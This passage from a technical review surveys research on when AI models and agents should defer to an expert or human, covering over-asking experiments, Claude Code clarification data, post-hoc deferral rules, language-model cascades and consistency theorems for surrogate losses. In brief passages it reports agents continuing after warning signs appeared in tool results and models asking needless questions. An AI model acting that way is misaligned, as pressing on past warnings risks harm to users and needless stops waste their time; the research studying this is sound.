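One of their findings weakens the argument from context. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool result but carried on, so having the information in context evidently does not ensure that the agent stops.

Models can also ask for help too often. You et al. gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert for a points deduction. The models were told the expert's accuracy and the size of the deduction. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert. At the highest deduction, a model that consulted the expert ended up with at most −0.5 points even if the expert was correct, while a model that answered wrongly on its own lost no points.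 Asking was therefore always a mistake at that deduction, but the models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions.

All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, so their doubts did carry information. But they were bad at weighing those doubts against the other quantities in the decision. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the change was between −4 and +6. Even on a purely numerical version of the problem, with the accuracies and costs stated, the models picked the better action only 58% to 69% of the time. This rose to between 83% and 99.7% when the prompt also gave the expected score of each action.

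### How often deployed agents ask

Models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran 100 sessions with each on the same set of incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%.

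Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of data on real use, covering about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. According to the software vendor Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

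Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode may also affect the figures. Complex tasks usually leave more for the user to decide, so a model could ask more often on them without being any better at predicting its own mistakes.

When Claude classified its own reasons for stopping, 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% asked about a vague or incomplete request, and 12% asked for missing credentials or access. Only 11% sought approval before an action. A rejector that estimates the chance of an error does not address most of these stops, because the agent needs something only the user can supply. This is perhaps the best practical argument for leaving these decisions to the acting model.

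### Prompted abstention and the effect of training

The simplest way to let a model decide is to tell it that it may decline, but in code generation this seems to work badly. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) told four code models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know", which carried no penalty. In their example, a model asked for a program that checks whether a number is a difference of two squares wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. They describe the same tendency to answer wrongly rather than decline in all four models, but they give no deferral rates. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and were not working as agents, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to agents.

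Their measurements of token probabilities help explain the failure. On one benchmark, none of the programs in CodeLlama's most confident 10% worked, and the same was true of QwenCoder. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't fix this kind of problem. It raised the average confidence of another model, OpenCoder, in its failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, without making it clearly better at telling them apart from working ones.

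Supporters of self-judgement can reply that these models were never trained in when to defer. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions, and Trinh and colleagues tested such training. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, and a further reward for the share of blockers found lowers that threshold. The trained model asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which matters for agents because no training set can cover everything they do.

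The test used only 30 held-out tasks in each domain. Every task contained blockers that a simulated human could resolve, so the model had no practice with complete requests, where it should ask nothing, or with users who don't know the answer.

You and colleagues also trained models to make better choices about consulting the expert. Training cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions under similar conditions. But the models became less consistent, more often making different choices when asking had the same expected score.

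In a separate test, You and colleagues had eight models either answer trivia questions or refer them to a larger model. When an external rule made that choice by expected score, it earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A simpler rule that used each model's average accuracy and ignored its confidence on the particular question did just as well. The gain therefore came from applying the scoring system correctly, not from knowing which answers were doubtful.

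## The middle position: deferral rules attached to a frozen model

In a trivia test by You and colleagues, an external rule beat the models' own choices without changing any model's weights. A post-hoc deferral rule also leaves the acting model's weights unchanged. A separate function, fitted after the model is trained, uses the model's outputs as evidence about a case and decides whether to defer. The main argument for this design is that most organisations can't retrain a large model just to teach it when to defer.

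A technical problem with joint training also motivated the method. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) found that joint training can leave the acting model undertrained when every deferral carries a fixed charge, and *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) finds that the problem is inherent when there are several experts. The 2022 paper proposes two remedies. The first estimates how likely the model and the expert are to be wrong on each case, and defers if the model's chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than the charge. The estimates don't depend on the charge, so an operator can change it without retraining anything. The second freezes the classifier's outputs and trains only the deferral score, with the charge built into the training objective. The first remedy did slightly better on real images, but the second did better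 on a synthetic problem where a linear model could not estimate probabilities reliably.

### The recipe

A developer starts with labelled cases that the acting model did not train on, runs the frozen model on them, and collects the expert's answers to the same cases. Each case then gets a label:

z = (1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the model is right, otherwise 0)

The label z is +1 where deferring would have fixed an error, −1 where it would have introduced one, and 0 where it would have made no difference. A small network learns to predict z from the model's output probabilities. Averaged over similar cases, z equals q − p, the expert's accuracy minus the model's, so the network estimates the quantity that the optimal rule compares with the deferral cost. The developer needs the expert's answers only for training, because the deployed rule uses only the probabilities the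 acting model has already produced.

Jitkrittum and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, which adds almost no computation to running the model. They also tried softer training targets, such as the expert model's confidence in its own answer.

If deferring carries no penalty, the cases labelled 0 can be dropped. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that the task then reduces to ordinary classification on the cases where only the model or only the expert is right. This shortcut fails when deferring carries a penalty. Suppose that on some kind of case the model and the expert are both right 98% of the time, and only the expert is right the other 2%. A classifier trained on that 2% would always recommend deferring, but deferring would raise accuracy by only 0.02, too little to justify a penalty of 0.10.

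The last step is to choose a cutoff. An operator who knows the costs can use D/E. One with a fixed number of reviewers can sort the held-out cases by score and pick the cutoff that sends the reviewers as many cases as they can read. Some newer methods choose the cutoff to meet a statistical guarantee. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model states its confidence as a whole number, and a correction fitted on held-out data turns this into a probability. The chosen cutoff has a certified bound on the error rate among the answers that don't go to a human. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence score with a set of plausible answers and passes the question on if the set contains more than one. If each model's set misses the right answer at most 5% of the time, the set a two-model cascade answers from contains the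 right answer at least 90% of the time.

### When plain confidence suffices

Training a deferral rule is worthwhile only if it beats a simple cutoff on the acting model's confidence. In theory, the cutoff is enough when the expert is about equally reliable on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on images, using a larger classifier as the expert.

With standard training data, the learned rules did little or no better than the confidence cutoff. The researchers then trained the expert to specialise in dogs, using every dog picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only a fraction of the other pictures. As that fraction shrank, the confidence cutoff kept sending pictures to the expert that it was bad at classifying, while the learned rules picked out the dog pictures to send.

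The confidence cutoff failed in a different way when labels were noisy. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, so both classifiers could only guess on those classes. The cutoff wasted deferrals on them, but a learned rule can let the first classifier handle the cases with the lowest confidence.

To test distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data, they trained both classifiers on 500 pictures of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger classifier did better on the rare classes, and the rule trained to predict z learned this and deferred those images.

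Learned rules also have weaknesses. If the acting model's outputs carry no information about when the expert errs, the best estimate of q is a constant, and the learned rule reduces to a confidence cutoff. A learned rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, the rule trained to predict z did well on its training data but badly on new images, even though its network was small.

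Confidence cutoffs can also fail in recent systems. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a chain of models that check text for errors, each passing its least confident items to the next. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model passed along 20–30% of items. For another type, the chain was less accurate than its strongest model alone at every deferral rate tested.

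### Confidence in a whole sentence

A language model produces a probability for every token it writes, rather than one for each class as an image classifier does. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, studied how to turn this sequence of probabilities into a deferral score.

The obvious confidence score, the probability of the whole answer, penalises length because it is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 10-token answer scores 90% and a 100-token answer scores 37%, although the model was equally sure at every step. Some suspicion of long outputs is reasonable, because the small models in these experiments often fell into repetition, but a rule based on this score defers too many of them.

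Averaging the tokens' log-probabilities causes the opposite problem. In translation, the models were least certain about the first few tokens, so short answers had low averages and the system deferred too many of them. An average can also hide low confidence in the one token that matters. If 99 tokens of a 100-token answer have a probability of 99% and one, perhaps a name or a date, has 5%, the average converts back to a probability of 96%. That is higher than the average for a five-token answer with 95% on every token.

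Gupta and colleagues instead used quantiles of the token probabilities. The 0 quantile is the probability of the least likely token, which catches isolated guesses, and the 0.8 quantile is the value that 80% of the probabilities fall below. No single quantile worked well on every task, so they fed a range of quantiles, along with the sum and the average, into a small network. They trained this network to recognise cases where the small model was wrong and the large model was right.

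They tested these scores with models from Google's FLAN-T5 family. The table shows answer quality averaged over all deferral rates, as a percentage change from deferring at random:

| Task | Whole-answer probability | Average | Least likely token | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule | Learned rule with a large-model embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 | +12.2 |
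| TriviaQA (trivia) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 | +19.6 |
| ANLI-R1 (inference) | +4.6 | +3.6 | +6.6 | +2.8 | +6.6 | +12.5 |
| TyDiQA (Swahili questions) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| WMT (French to English) | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.9 |

On trivia, deferring based on whole-answer probability was much worse than choosing at random. Without the embedding, the learned rule was best or tied for best on 10 of 17 datasets. Gupta and colleagues say it lost only by minimal margins on the others, but that understates the gap on the Swahili questions, where whole-answer probability gained almost twice as much as the learned rule.

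The last column adds an internal signal from an early layer of the large model. The signal helped most on classification tasks, where the answer is only a token or two long. But getting it requires starting to run the large model on every question, which reduces the saving.

### After token probabilities

These were small models even in 2024, and Gupta and colleagues warned that training a model to be a chat assistant can make its probabilities less reliable. Later work therefore often compares several answers instead. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) puts each question to several small models and defers if their answers differ in meaning. This requires no training or token probabilities. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) adds a human at the end of the chain and uses separate cutoffs for confidence and for uncertainty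 about that confidence.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested a score based on repeated sampling. They sampled ten answers to each question from one small model, grouped them by meaning, and measured how widely they spread across the groups. On 250 school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter expert, this score had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors. Average token probability had an AUROC of only 0.647, which fell below 0.5 on synthetic arithmetic problems. They suspect that harder problems lead to longer written working, full of predictable connecting phrases that raise the average probability.

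The same score was worse at predicting whether deferring would help, with an AUROC of 0.734. The small model got 63% of the problems wrong, but the large model could fix less than a third of those errors. Both models failed on the rest, where the small model's answers were just as scattered. The recipe therefore labels cases by comparing the two models, not just by marking the acting model's mistakes. On another small arithmetic set, adding a probe trained on the label "the small model is wrong and the large one is right" raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895. However, the test set had only 26 problems, and Pishehvar and colleagues don't report how well problem length alone would have done on it.

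On the main arithmetic set, a simple count of digits and operations predicted the small model's errors about as well as the ten samples did. On the school problems, the sampling score clearly beat a difficulty estimate taken from the worked solutions. Deferring 56% of those problems to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone, because the system kept some problems that only the small model got right. But taking ten samples per question made the system 39% more expensive than always using the large model. With five samples, it was slightly cheaper than the large model and still more accurate, at 52.0%.

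### Density-ratio deferral

Soen and colleagues replaced the regression on z with a training task that starts from two reweighted copies of the held-out data. One copy gives more weight to cases that the acting model handles well, and the other gives more weight to cases that the expert handles well. Each case's weight is exp(−loss/γ), where the temperature γ controls how sharply an error reduces the weight. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5, as in their main experiments, a case has a weight of 1 when the answer is right and 0.135 when it is wrong.

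A small classifier then trains on both copies, so it sees every case twice, once with each weight, and learns to tell which copy a case came from. In effect, it estimates the ratio between the two weights, which is the "density ratio" in the method's name. The system defers if a new case looks much more typical of the expert's copy.

For cases where the model is right with probability p and the expert with probability q, that ratio is

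[p + 0.135(1 − p)] / [q + 0.135(1 − q)]

The score is 0.86 when the model is at 80% and the expert is at 95%, and 0.97 when the model is at 60% and the expert is at 62%. With a cutoff of 0.9, the system defers the 80% case and keeps the 60% one, which no cutoff on the model's confidence alone can do.

A ratio can rank cases differently from a difference, though. A model at 10% with an expert at 20% gives 0.72, so the system would defer this case before the 80% one, even though the expert's advantage is smaller (0.10 against 0.15). Soen and colleagues prove that using different temperatures for the model and the expert can remove this distortion when answers are either right or wrong, but each choice of temperatures is exact for only one deferral cost.

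In their experiments, they nevertheless trained one scorer with equal temperatures and varied its cutoff from deferring nothing to deferring everything. They used CIFAR-100 and several sets of medical images, including versions with noisy labels, rare classes or a specialist expert. Most methods performed similarly on clean data. On the altered versions, the density-ratio rule was usually best or second best, and it consistently beat plain confidence. An older two-stage method beat it on one medical dataset at deferral rates below about 30%, but fell well behind at higher rates.

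The closest competitor was the simple regression on z. It did better than the density ratio with rare classes on CIFAR-100 and with a specialist expert on skin images, but failed badly with a specialist on another medical dataset, PathMNIST. The density ratio's advantage is therefore that it avoids the worst failures, although it doesn't always win. Soen and colleagues trained every deferral rule on clean held-out data that resembled the test data. Their results show that a rule can compensate for flaws in how the two classifiers were trained, but not that it would still work if the incoming cases changed after it was fitted. Soen and colleagues warn that such a change could hurt performance.

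### Learning to reject with a fixed predictor

Cost aside, the acting model sometimes has to stay fixed so that people can mark its outputs as acceptable or not. Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, worked on editing a sentence from an encyclopedia article so that it makes sense on its own. A sentence can have many correct edits, but the training data list only one, so no program can reliably check whether a new output is acceptable. During joint training the model's outputs keep changing, so people would have to keep marking new ones, whereas they can mark a frozen model's outputs once.

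Mohri and colleagues labeled 2,000 outputs by hand, sometimes spending several minutes on one, and judged 89% acceptable. They then fine-tuned a large language model as a rejector that reads both the original text and the edit.

Their surrogate loss for a rejector score r is

exp[(α/2)(r − a)] + c × exp(−βr)

where a is +1 for an acceptable output and −1 for a bad one, and c is the price of rejecting. The left-hand term pushes the score down. With α at 4, as in the experiments, it is about 55 times as large for a bad output as for an acceptable one with the same score. The right-hand term pushes the score up, to discourage needless rejections. A fixed relation between α and β makes zero the right cutoff for the chosen price, so nobody has to search for one afterwards.

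With c at 0.07, the system kept 90.6% of the outputs, and the error rate among them fell from 11.0% to 5.1%. It caught a little over half of the bad edits and discarded good ones amounting to about 3% of all outputs. A perfect rejector could have kept about 93.6% at a 5% error rate. A rejector trained with the standard classification loss kept only about 64.4% at the system's error rate. That gap may partly reflect a poorly placed cutoff, because the standard method set its cutoff using about 250 examples, fewer than 30 of them bad.

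The rejector is less flexible than Soen and colleagues' scorer because its cutoff is built in. It suits one penalty for deferring and must normally be retrained for another, although Mohri and colleagues did shift the cutoff slightly for their two most extreme settings.

### What freezing the model gives up

A frozen model can't specialise in the cases that the expert handles badly. By Charusaie and colleagues' analysis, this probably matters least for the large models that cost the most to retrain. A developer who trains a small model from scratch stands to lose more by freezing it, but can combine joint training with a deferral rule fitted afterwards. Narasimhan and colleagues first trained their classifiers with a joint objective that had no penalty for deferring, then froze them and fitted the deferral rule.

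A post-hoc rule also inherits the frozen model's errors. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound on the extra loss, with one term for errors in the model's probabilities and another for errors in the estimate of the expert's reliability. Better data on the expert reduces only the second term.

Finally, the rule is fitted to one particular model and expert. Every label compares the two, so the labels go out of date when either changes. Refitting a small network takes little computing, but the new labels may be expensive. If the expert is a hospital's radiologists and the staff changes, the hospital needs new readings of the same scans. If the acting model changes, the old readings are still useful, and on tasks with fixed answers a program can score the new model automatically. On open-ended tasks like sentence editing, someone has to mark the new model's outputs by hand.

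A mismatch can also go unnoticed, because the rule still returns a score for every case. In one of Pishehvar and colleagues' experiments, the system decided whether to defer by finding stored questions similar to the new one and using their recorded outcomes. It measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Twice, the researchers built the store with one embedding model and searched it with another, and in the worse case the AUROC fell below 0.5. They noticed only because the similarity scores had dropped almost to zero, and then added an automatic warning.

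## What the consistency guarantees promise and where they stop

A deferral rule can fail without visible signs, so an operator would want some mathematical assurance before relying on one. Most of the theorems concern consistency, which links the loss a developer can minimise in training to the operator's loss in use.

### Why the deferral loss needs a substitute

For a case with true label y and expert's answer m, the deferral loss is 1[h(x) ≠ y] if the system answers and 1[m ≠ y] if it defers, plus any penalty for deferring. Neural networks learn through many small changes to their weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But the deferral loss changes only when a decision flips, so almost every small change to the weights leaves it unchanged, and training has no direction to follow.

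Searching for the best system directly doesn't work in general either. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) study the simplest version, with a linear predictor, a linear rejector and two classes. They prove that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip, unless NP = RP (which most complexity theorists believe is false). Without deferral, linear programming solves the corresponding problem efficiently. The paper also gives an exact method based on integer programming, but it needs two binary variables for every training case and works only for datasets of moderate size.

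Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss. The theorems are about when this substitution is safe.

### Deriving a surrogate

The surrogate in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* treats deferral as one more class. A network produces a score for each of K classes and one for deferring. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares s₁, …, s_K and s_defer, which add up to 1. The loss on one case is

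−log s_y − 1[m = y] × log s_defer

When the expert is wrong, only the first term remains, which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers. When the expert is right, the second term also rewards a large deferral share, and the two terms compete because the shares have a fixed total.

Now take all the cases that look like a given input x. Let η_k be the probability that the true class is k, and q the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is

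−(η₁ log s₁ + … + η_K log s_K) − q log s_defer

At the minimum, the ratio of weight to share must be the same for every action. Otherwise, moving a little share from an action with a low ratio to one with a high ratio would reduce the loss. The weights add up to 1 + q and the shares to 1, so the common ratio is 1 + q, and

s_k = η_k / (1 + q) and s_defer = q / (1 + q)

Dividing all the values by the same number keeps their order, so the system defers when q is at least as large as the highest class probability. This is the optimal rule for a fallible expert when deferring carries no penalty.

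Suppose the most likely class has probability 0.6 and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The shares are 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 for that class, 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for deferring, and the remaining 0.22 for the other classes. The system defers, which is correct because the expert errs 20% of the time and the classifier would err 40%.

The shares are not probabilities of being right, so an operator can't compare the 0.44 with a threshold of 75%. Solving the second equation for q gives s_defer/(1 − s_defer), which recovers the 0.8, but this conversion is reliable only at the optimum. If an imperfectly trained network gives deferral a share of 0.6, the formula gives a 150% probability that the expert is right.

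### Three kinds of consistency

Let R_def(h) be the average deferral loss of a system h and R_sur(h) its average surrogate loss. A star marks the lowest value that any system in a family can reach. A surrogate is **Bayes-consistent** if, for any sequence of systems h₁, h₂, …,

R_sur(h_n) − R*_sur(all) → 0 implies R_def(h_n) − R*_def(all) → 0

where "all" means all possible functions. The derivation above is essentially the proof that Mozannar and Sontag's loss has this property.

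Nobody trains over all possible functions. Developers pick a family H, such as linear functions or networks of a certain shape, and **H-consistency** compares the system with the best in that family. The usual statement is a bound:

R_def(h) − R*_def(H) + M_def(H) ≤ Γ(R_sur(h) − R*_sur(H) + M_sur(H))

Here Γ is a non-decreasing, concave function with Γ(0) = 0. M(H) is the minimisability gap, the amount by which the loss would fall if one could pick a different member of H for each input instead of one member for all inputs. The gap is zero when H contains every function, so these bounds imply Bayes consistency. When H is restricted, M_sur(H) can be large, and then the right-hand side stays large however well training goes.

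**Realizable H-consistency** applies only when some system in H has a deferral loss of zero. Every system in H that minimises the surrogate must then also have a deferral loss of zero. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) shows that, in learning to defer, neither this property nor an H-consistency bound implies the other.

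A surrogate loss can be realizable-consistent and still fail badly. Mozannar and Sontag extended the training objective of Madras and colleagues to many classes and proved that the extended objective is realizable-consistent for linear models and neural networks, but not Bayes-consistent. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with it learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so answering always seemed better than deferring.

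Both designs can also be Bayes-consistent. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* acknowledges that its two-model baseline, which compares a classifier's confidence with a second model's estimate of the expert, has this property. Joint training beat that baseline because data and model capacity were limited, and Bayes consistency doesn't account for those limits.

### How much the surrogate's error can grow

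Consistency is a statement about a limit, but some theorems also bound the loss of a system that has not quite reached it. For two classes and a fixed price c for abstaining, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri prove in *Learning with Rejection* that

excess deferral loss ≤ excess surrogate loss × 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c))

where "excess" means the distance from the lowest value that any functions could reach. The factor is about 2.1 at c = 0.2 and about 18 at c = 0.45. If training stops 0.01 above the surrogate's minimum, the system's deferral loss is within 0.021 of the best possible at the lower price, but perhaps only within 0.18 at the higher one. That is a weak assurance when a system that never answers loses 0.45.

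An operator can't compute the bound, because nobody knows the surrogate's minimum over all functions. The bound also concerns the true average loss, while a developer sees only a sample. Mozannar and Sontag give a separate bound for finite data with two classes. One of its terms grows as the expert errs less often, because the rejector then has fewer mistakes to learn from. With 1,000 training cases and an expert who is wrong on 5% of them, this term is as large as if the rejector had learned from only 25 cases.

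### The dispute over more than two classes

In *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the separate rejector beyond two classes and ran into a problem. (Their "calibration" means Bayes consistency, not the accuracy of stated probabilities.) With a fixed penalty c for abstaining, the right rejector depends only on the probability of the most likely class and abstains when this is below 1 − c. With two classes, that probability determines the other one, but with more, the remaining probability can be concentrated on one class or spread over many, and this difference affects the natural surrogate losses when it shouldn't.

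Their exponential loss has two tuning constants, α and β. Once the class scores are at their optimum, the rejector abstains when

(√η₁ + … + √η_K)² − 1 > c × β/α

With c = 0.2, the system should switch from abstaining to answering when the top class reaches a probability of 80%. If one other class has the remaining 20%, the switch happens at that point only when β/α is 4. If the 20% is spread evenly over nine other classes, β/α has to be 20. With β/α set to 4, the system abstains on an input it has a 98% chance of getting right if the last 2% is spread over nine classes. With β/α set to 20, it answers even when two classes are equally likely.

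Confidence thresholds avoid the problem. Ni and colleagues prove that if a classifier minimises cross-entropy or a similar loss over all functions, its outputs equal the class probabilities, and a confidence cutoff of 1 − c is then optimal, where c is the penalty for deferring. The penalty doesn't appear in the training loss, so changing it requires only a new cutoff. Their experiments also favoured this method, but they note that a consistent loss for the separate rejector might still exist.

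Mao and colleagues first proved a negative result that supports Ni and colleagues. For the usual form of surrogate, a consistency bound is possible only if the lowest average value of its classification part depends on the highest class probability alone. They then found three losses that meet this condition. The simplest is the mean absolute error, 1 − s_y, whose lowest average value is 1 minus the highest class probability, however the rest is distributed.

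This settled the theoretical question, but the losses are hard to use. When a hundred classes start with equal probabilities, the gradient of the mean absolute error with respect to the true class's score is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so learning starts very slowly. Of the other two losses, one needs a constraint that doesn't fit the standard softmax output and the other is not convex. Mao and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The bound for the mean absolute error is also loose. With ten classes, a surrogate loss 0.0001 above its minimum still allows an excess deferral loss of 0.2.

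Their two-stage method, which did better in their experiments, has a more useful guarantee. With the predictor h fixed, the rejector minimises

1[h(x) ≠ y] × Φ(−r(x)) + c × Φ(r(x))

where Φ is a standard decreasing loss such as the exponential exp(−t). The first term uses the predictor's actual mistakes, so the task becomes ordinary two-class learning with weights. The theorem compares the result with the best rejector in the chosen family for that particular predictor, which is all that a developer with a frozen model can hope for. In general the bound divides the remaining training error by c before applying Γ, so it weakens as deferrals get cheaper.

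### Guarantees for the models people train

Restricted model families remained a problem. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result that, for linear classifiers, minimizing a convex surrogate can lead to arbitrarily high error if even the best linear classifier makes some mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues then built synthetic data on which a linear predictor and a linear rejector can together make no errors, but every earlier method they tried, including the 2020 surrogate, failed to find a good pair.

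Their replacement is

−2 log(s_y + 1[m = y] × s_defer)

When the expert is right, answering correctly and deferring are equally good. This loss is zero for any split of probability between the two, as long as wrong classes get none. The 2020 loss is lowest when each gets half, so it keeps pulling the predictor towards cases the expert already handles. The new loss is realizable-consistent, but Mozannar and colleagues could not settle whether it is Bayes-consistent.

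Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved in 2024 that it is. They also found a surrogate, again based on the mean absolute error, that has all three guarantees for any way of weighting the expert's mistakes. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), they extended the guarantees to several experts, both for joint training and for a predictor that is already trained. Their realizability theorem for joint training with two or more experts requires a loss that stays bounded as the correct share goes to zero, which rules out the logarithm in cross-entropy. So the strongest theorems again apply to losses that are harder to train with than the one most developers use.

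### Underfitting

A consistent surrogate loss can still produce a poor classifier after a realistic amount of training when deferring is penalized or when there are several experts.

The charge for deferring distorts training through the weights in Mozannar and Sontag's general loss. Each action's weight is the highest cost among all actions minus its own cost. If the charge is 0.1 and the expert is wrong, deferring costs 1.1, a wrong label costs 1 and the correct label costs 0. The correct label therefore has a weight of 1.1, and every wrong label has a weight of 0.1. With 100 classes, the 99 wrong labels have a combined weight of 9.9. If all cases were like this one, the correct label's share would be 10% at the optimum. That is still the largest share, so the loss is consistent, but most of the training signal pushes the model to spread probability over wrong labels. Statisticians call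 this label smoothing. Narasimhan and colleagues developed their post-hoc estimators in response to it.

With several experts, the damage occurs even if deferring is free. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) derives a general surrogate that has one term for the correct label and one for each expert, and recovers the earlier softmax losses as special cases. With the cross-entropy version, the share of class k at the optimum is

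η_k / (1 + total accuracy of all experts)

In the earlier example, one expert with 80% accuracy gave the best class a share of 0.33. Ten such experts reduce it to 0.6/9 = 0.07. If the second most likely class has a probability of 0.3, the gap between the two classes' shares shrinks from 0.17 to 0.03, and a network trained on limited data can easily confuse them. The gap shrinks this much even if the ten experts are copies of one model and add no information.

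*When More Experts Hurt* measured the effect on ImageNet with simulated experts who each specialised in different dog breeds. More experts should have lowered the system's error rate:

| Number of experts | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| 12 | 46.4% | 41.5% | 57.7% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% | 66.6% | 42.3% |

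One-vs-all replaces the softmax with a yes-or-no score for each class and expert. The paper's remedy, PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), rewards only the highest-scoring expert at that point in training among those who were right on each training case. The denominator then becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2.

PiCCE was a less complete remedy on Chaoyang, an image dataset with real human experts. Going from two experts to eight raised the error rate from 1.3% to 3.4% with plain cross-entropy, and from 1.2% to 2.0% with PiCCE. With the one-vs-all version of PiCCE, the error rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%.

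PiCCE's consistency proof also requires that adding the best expert to any group of the other experts raises the chance that someone is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition can fail when two strong models make nearly identical mistakes and a weaker human makes different ones, because adding the human to a group with one of the models then helps more than adding the other model.

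*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) objects that PiCCE lowers the score of every correct expert except the winner, so an expert with a small early lead keeps winning, and a specialist who is right on a few rare cases may never recover. The paper also criticises the mean-absolute-error surrogate for several experts, because on any one case it depends only on the total share of the acceptable actions and doesn't rank the experts against each other.

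Their solution uses a softmax to estimate the class probabilities and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert to estimate the chance that this expert is right, instead of treating experts as extra classes. In the running example, these outputs would be 0.6 and 0.8 at the optimum, whether there were one expert or ten. The constant in their consistency bound doesn't grow with the number of experts if each expert's term keeps the same weight. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, their loss beat the additive cross-entropy loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

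After six years of work on joint losses, one of the better-supported methods for deferring to several experts is to estimate each probability on its own scale and then compare them. With fully separate networks, this amounts to the two-model baseline that Mozannar and Sontag tried to improve on in 2020, extended to one model per expert.

### From single cases to agents

Nearly all of these theorems assume that cases come independently from one fixed distribution, that the expert behaves the same way in use as in the training records, and that the system makes one decision per case. Mozannar and colleagues, for instance, model the human as a fixed function. None of these assumptions fits an agent well, because what it sees at each step depends on what it did before. If it deletes a file and only then asks for help, the expert faces a different problem from the one in the records. The reviewer's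 behavior can also change, as it did when Claude Code users stopped reading approval prompts closely.

Theorists have relaxed these assumptions one or two at a time. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, allow several decisions on one case. At each stage of their cascade, a classifier either answers or accepts a penalty to consult the next one, which brings new information. Working backwards from the last stage, as Shaikh did for self-escalation, they prove that their loss is Bayes-consistent if the newest information makes everything from earlier stages redundant for predicting the label. This condition is plausible when each model is better than the one before, but an agent may need a detail from the first step at the twentieth. An agent's actions can also change the right answer, which never happens in the cascade.

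*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers settings where the experts change. Cases arrive one at a time in any order, experts come and go, and their accuracy can drift. The system learns only whether the action it chose was right. Regret here means the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Dang and colleagues prove that after T cases the expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on average regret per case therefore falls towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many cases.

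The algorithm must sometimes act at random to learn about options it would not otherwise choose. It does so on case t with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. This is tolerable for sorting news articles, but few operators would let an agent with access to a bank account choose one action in ten at random.

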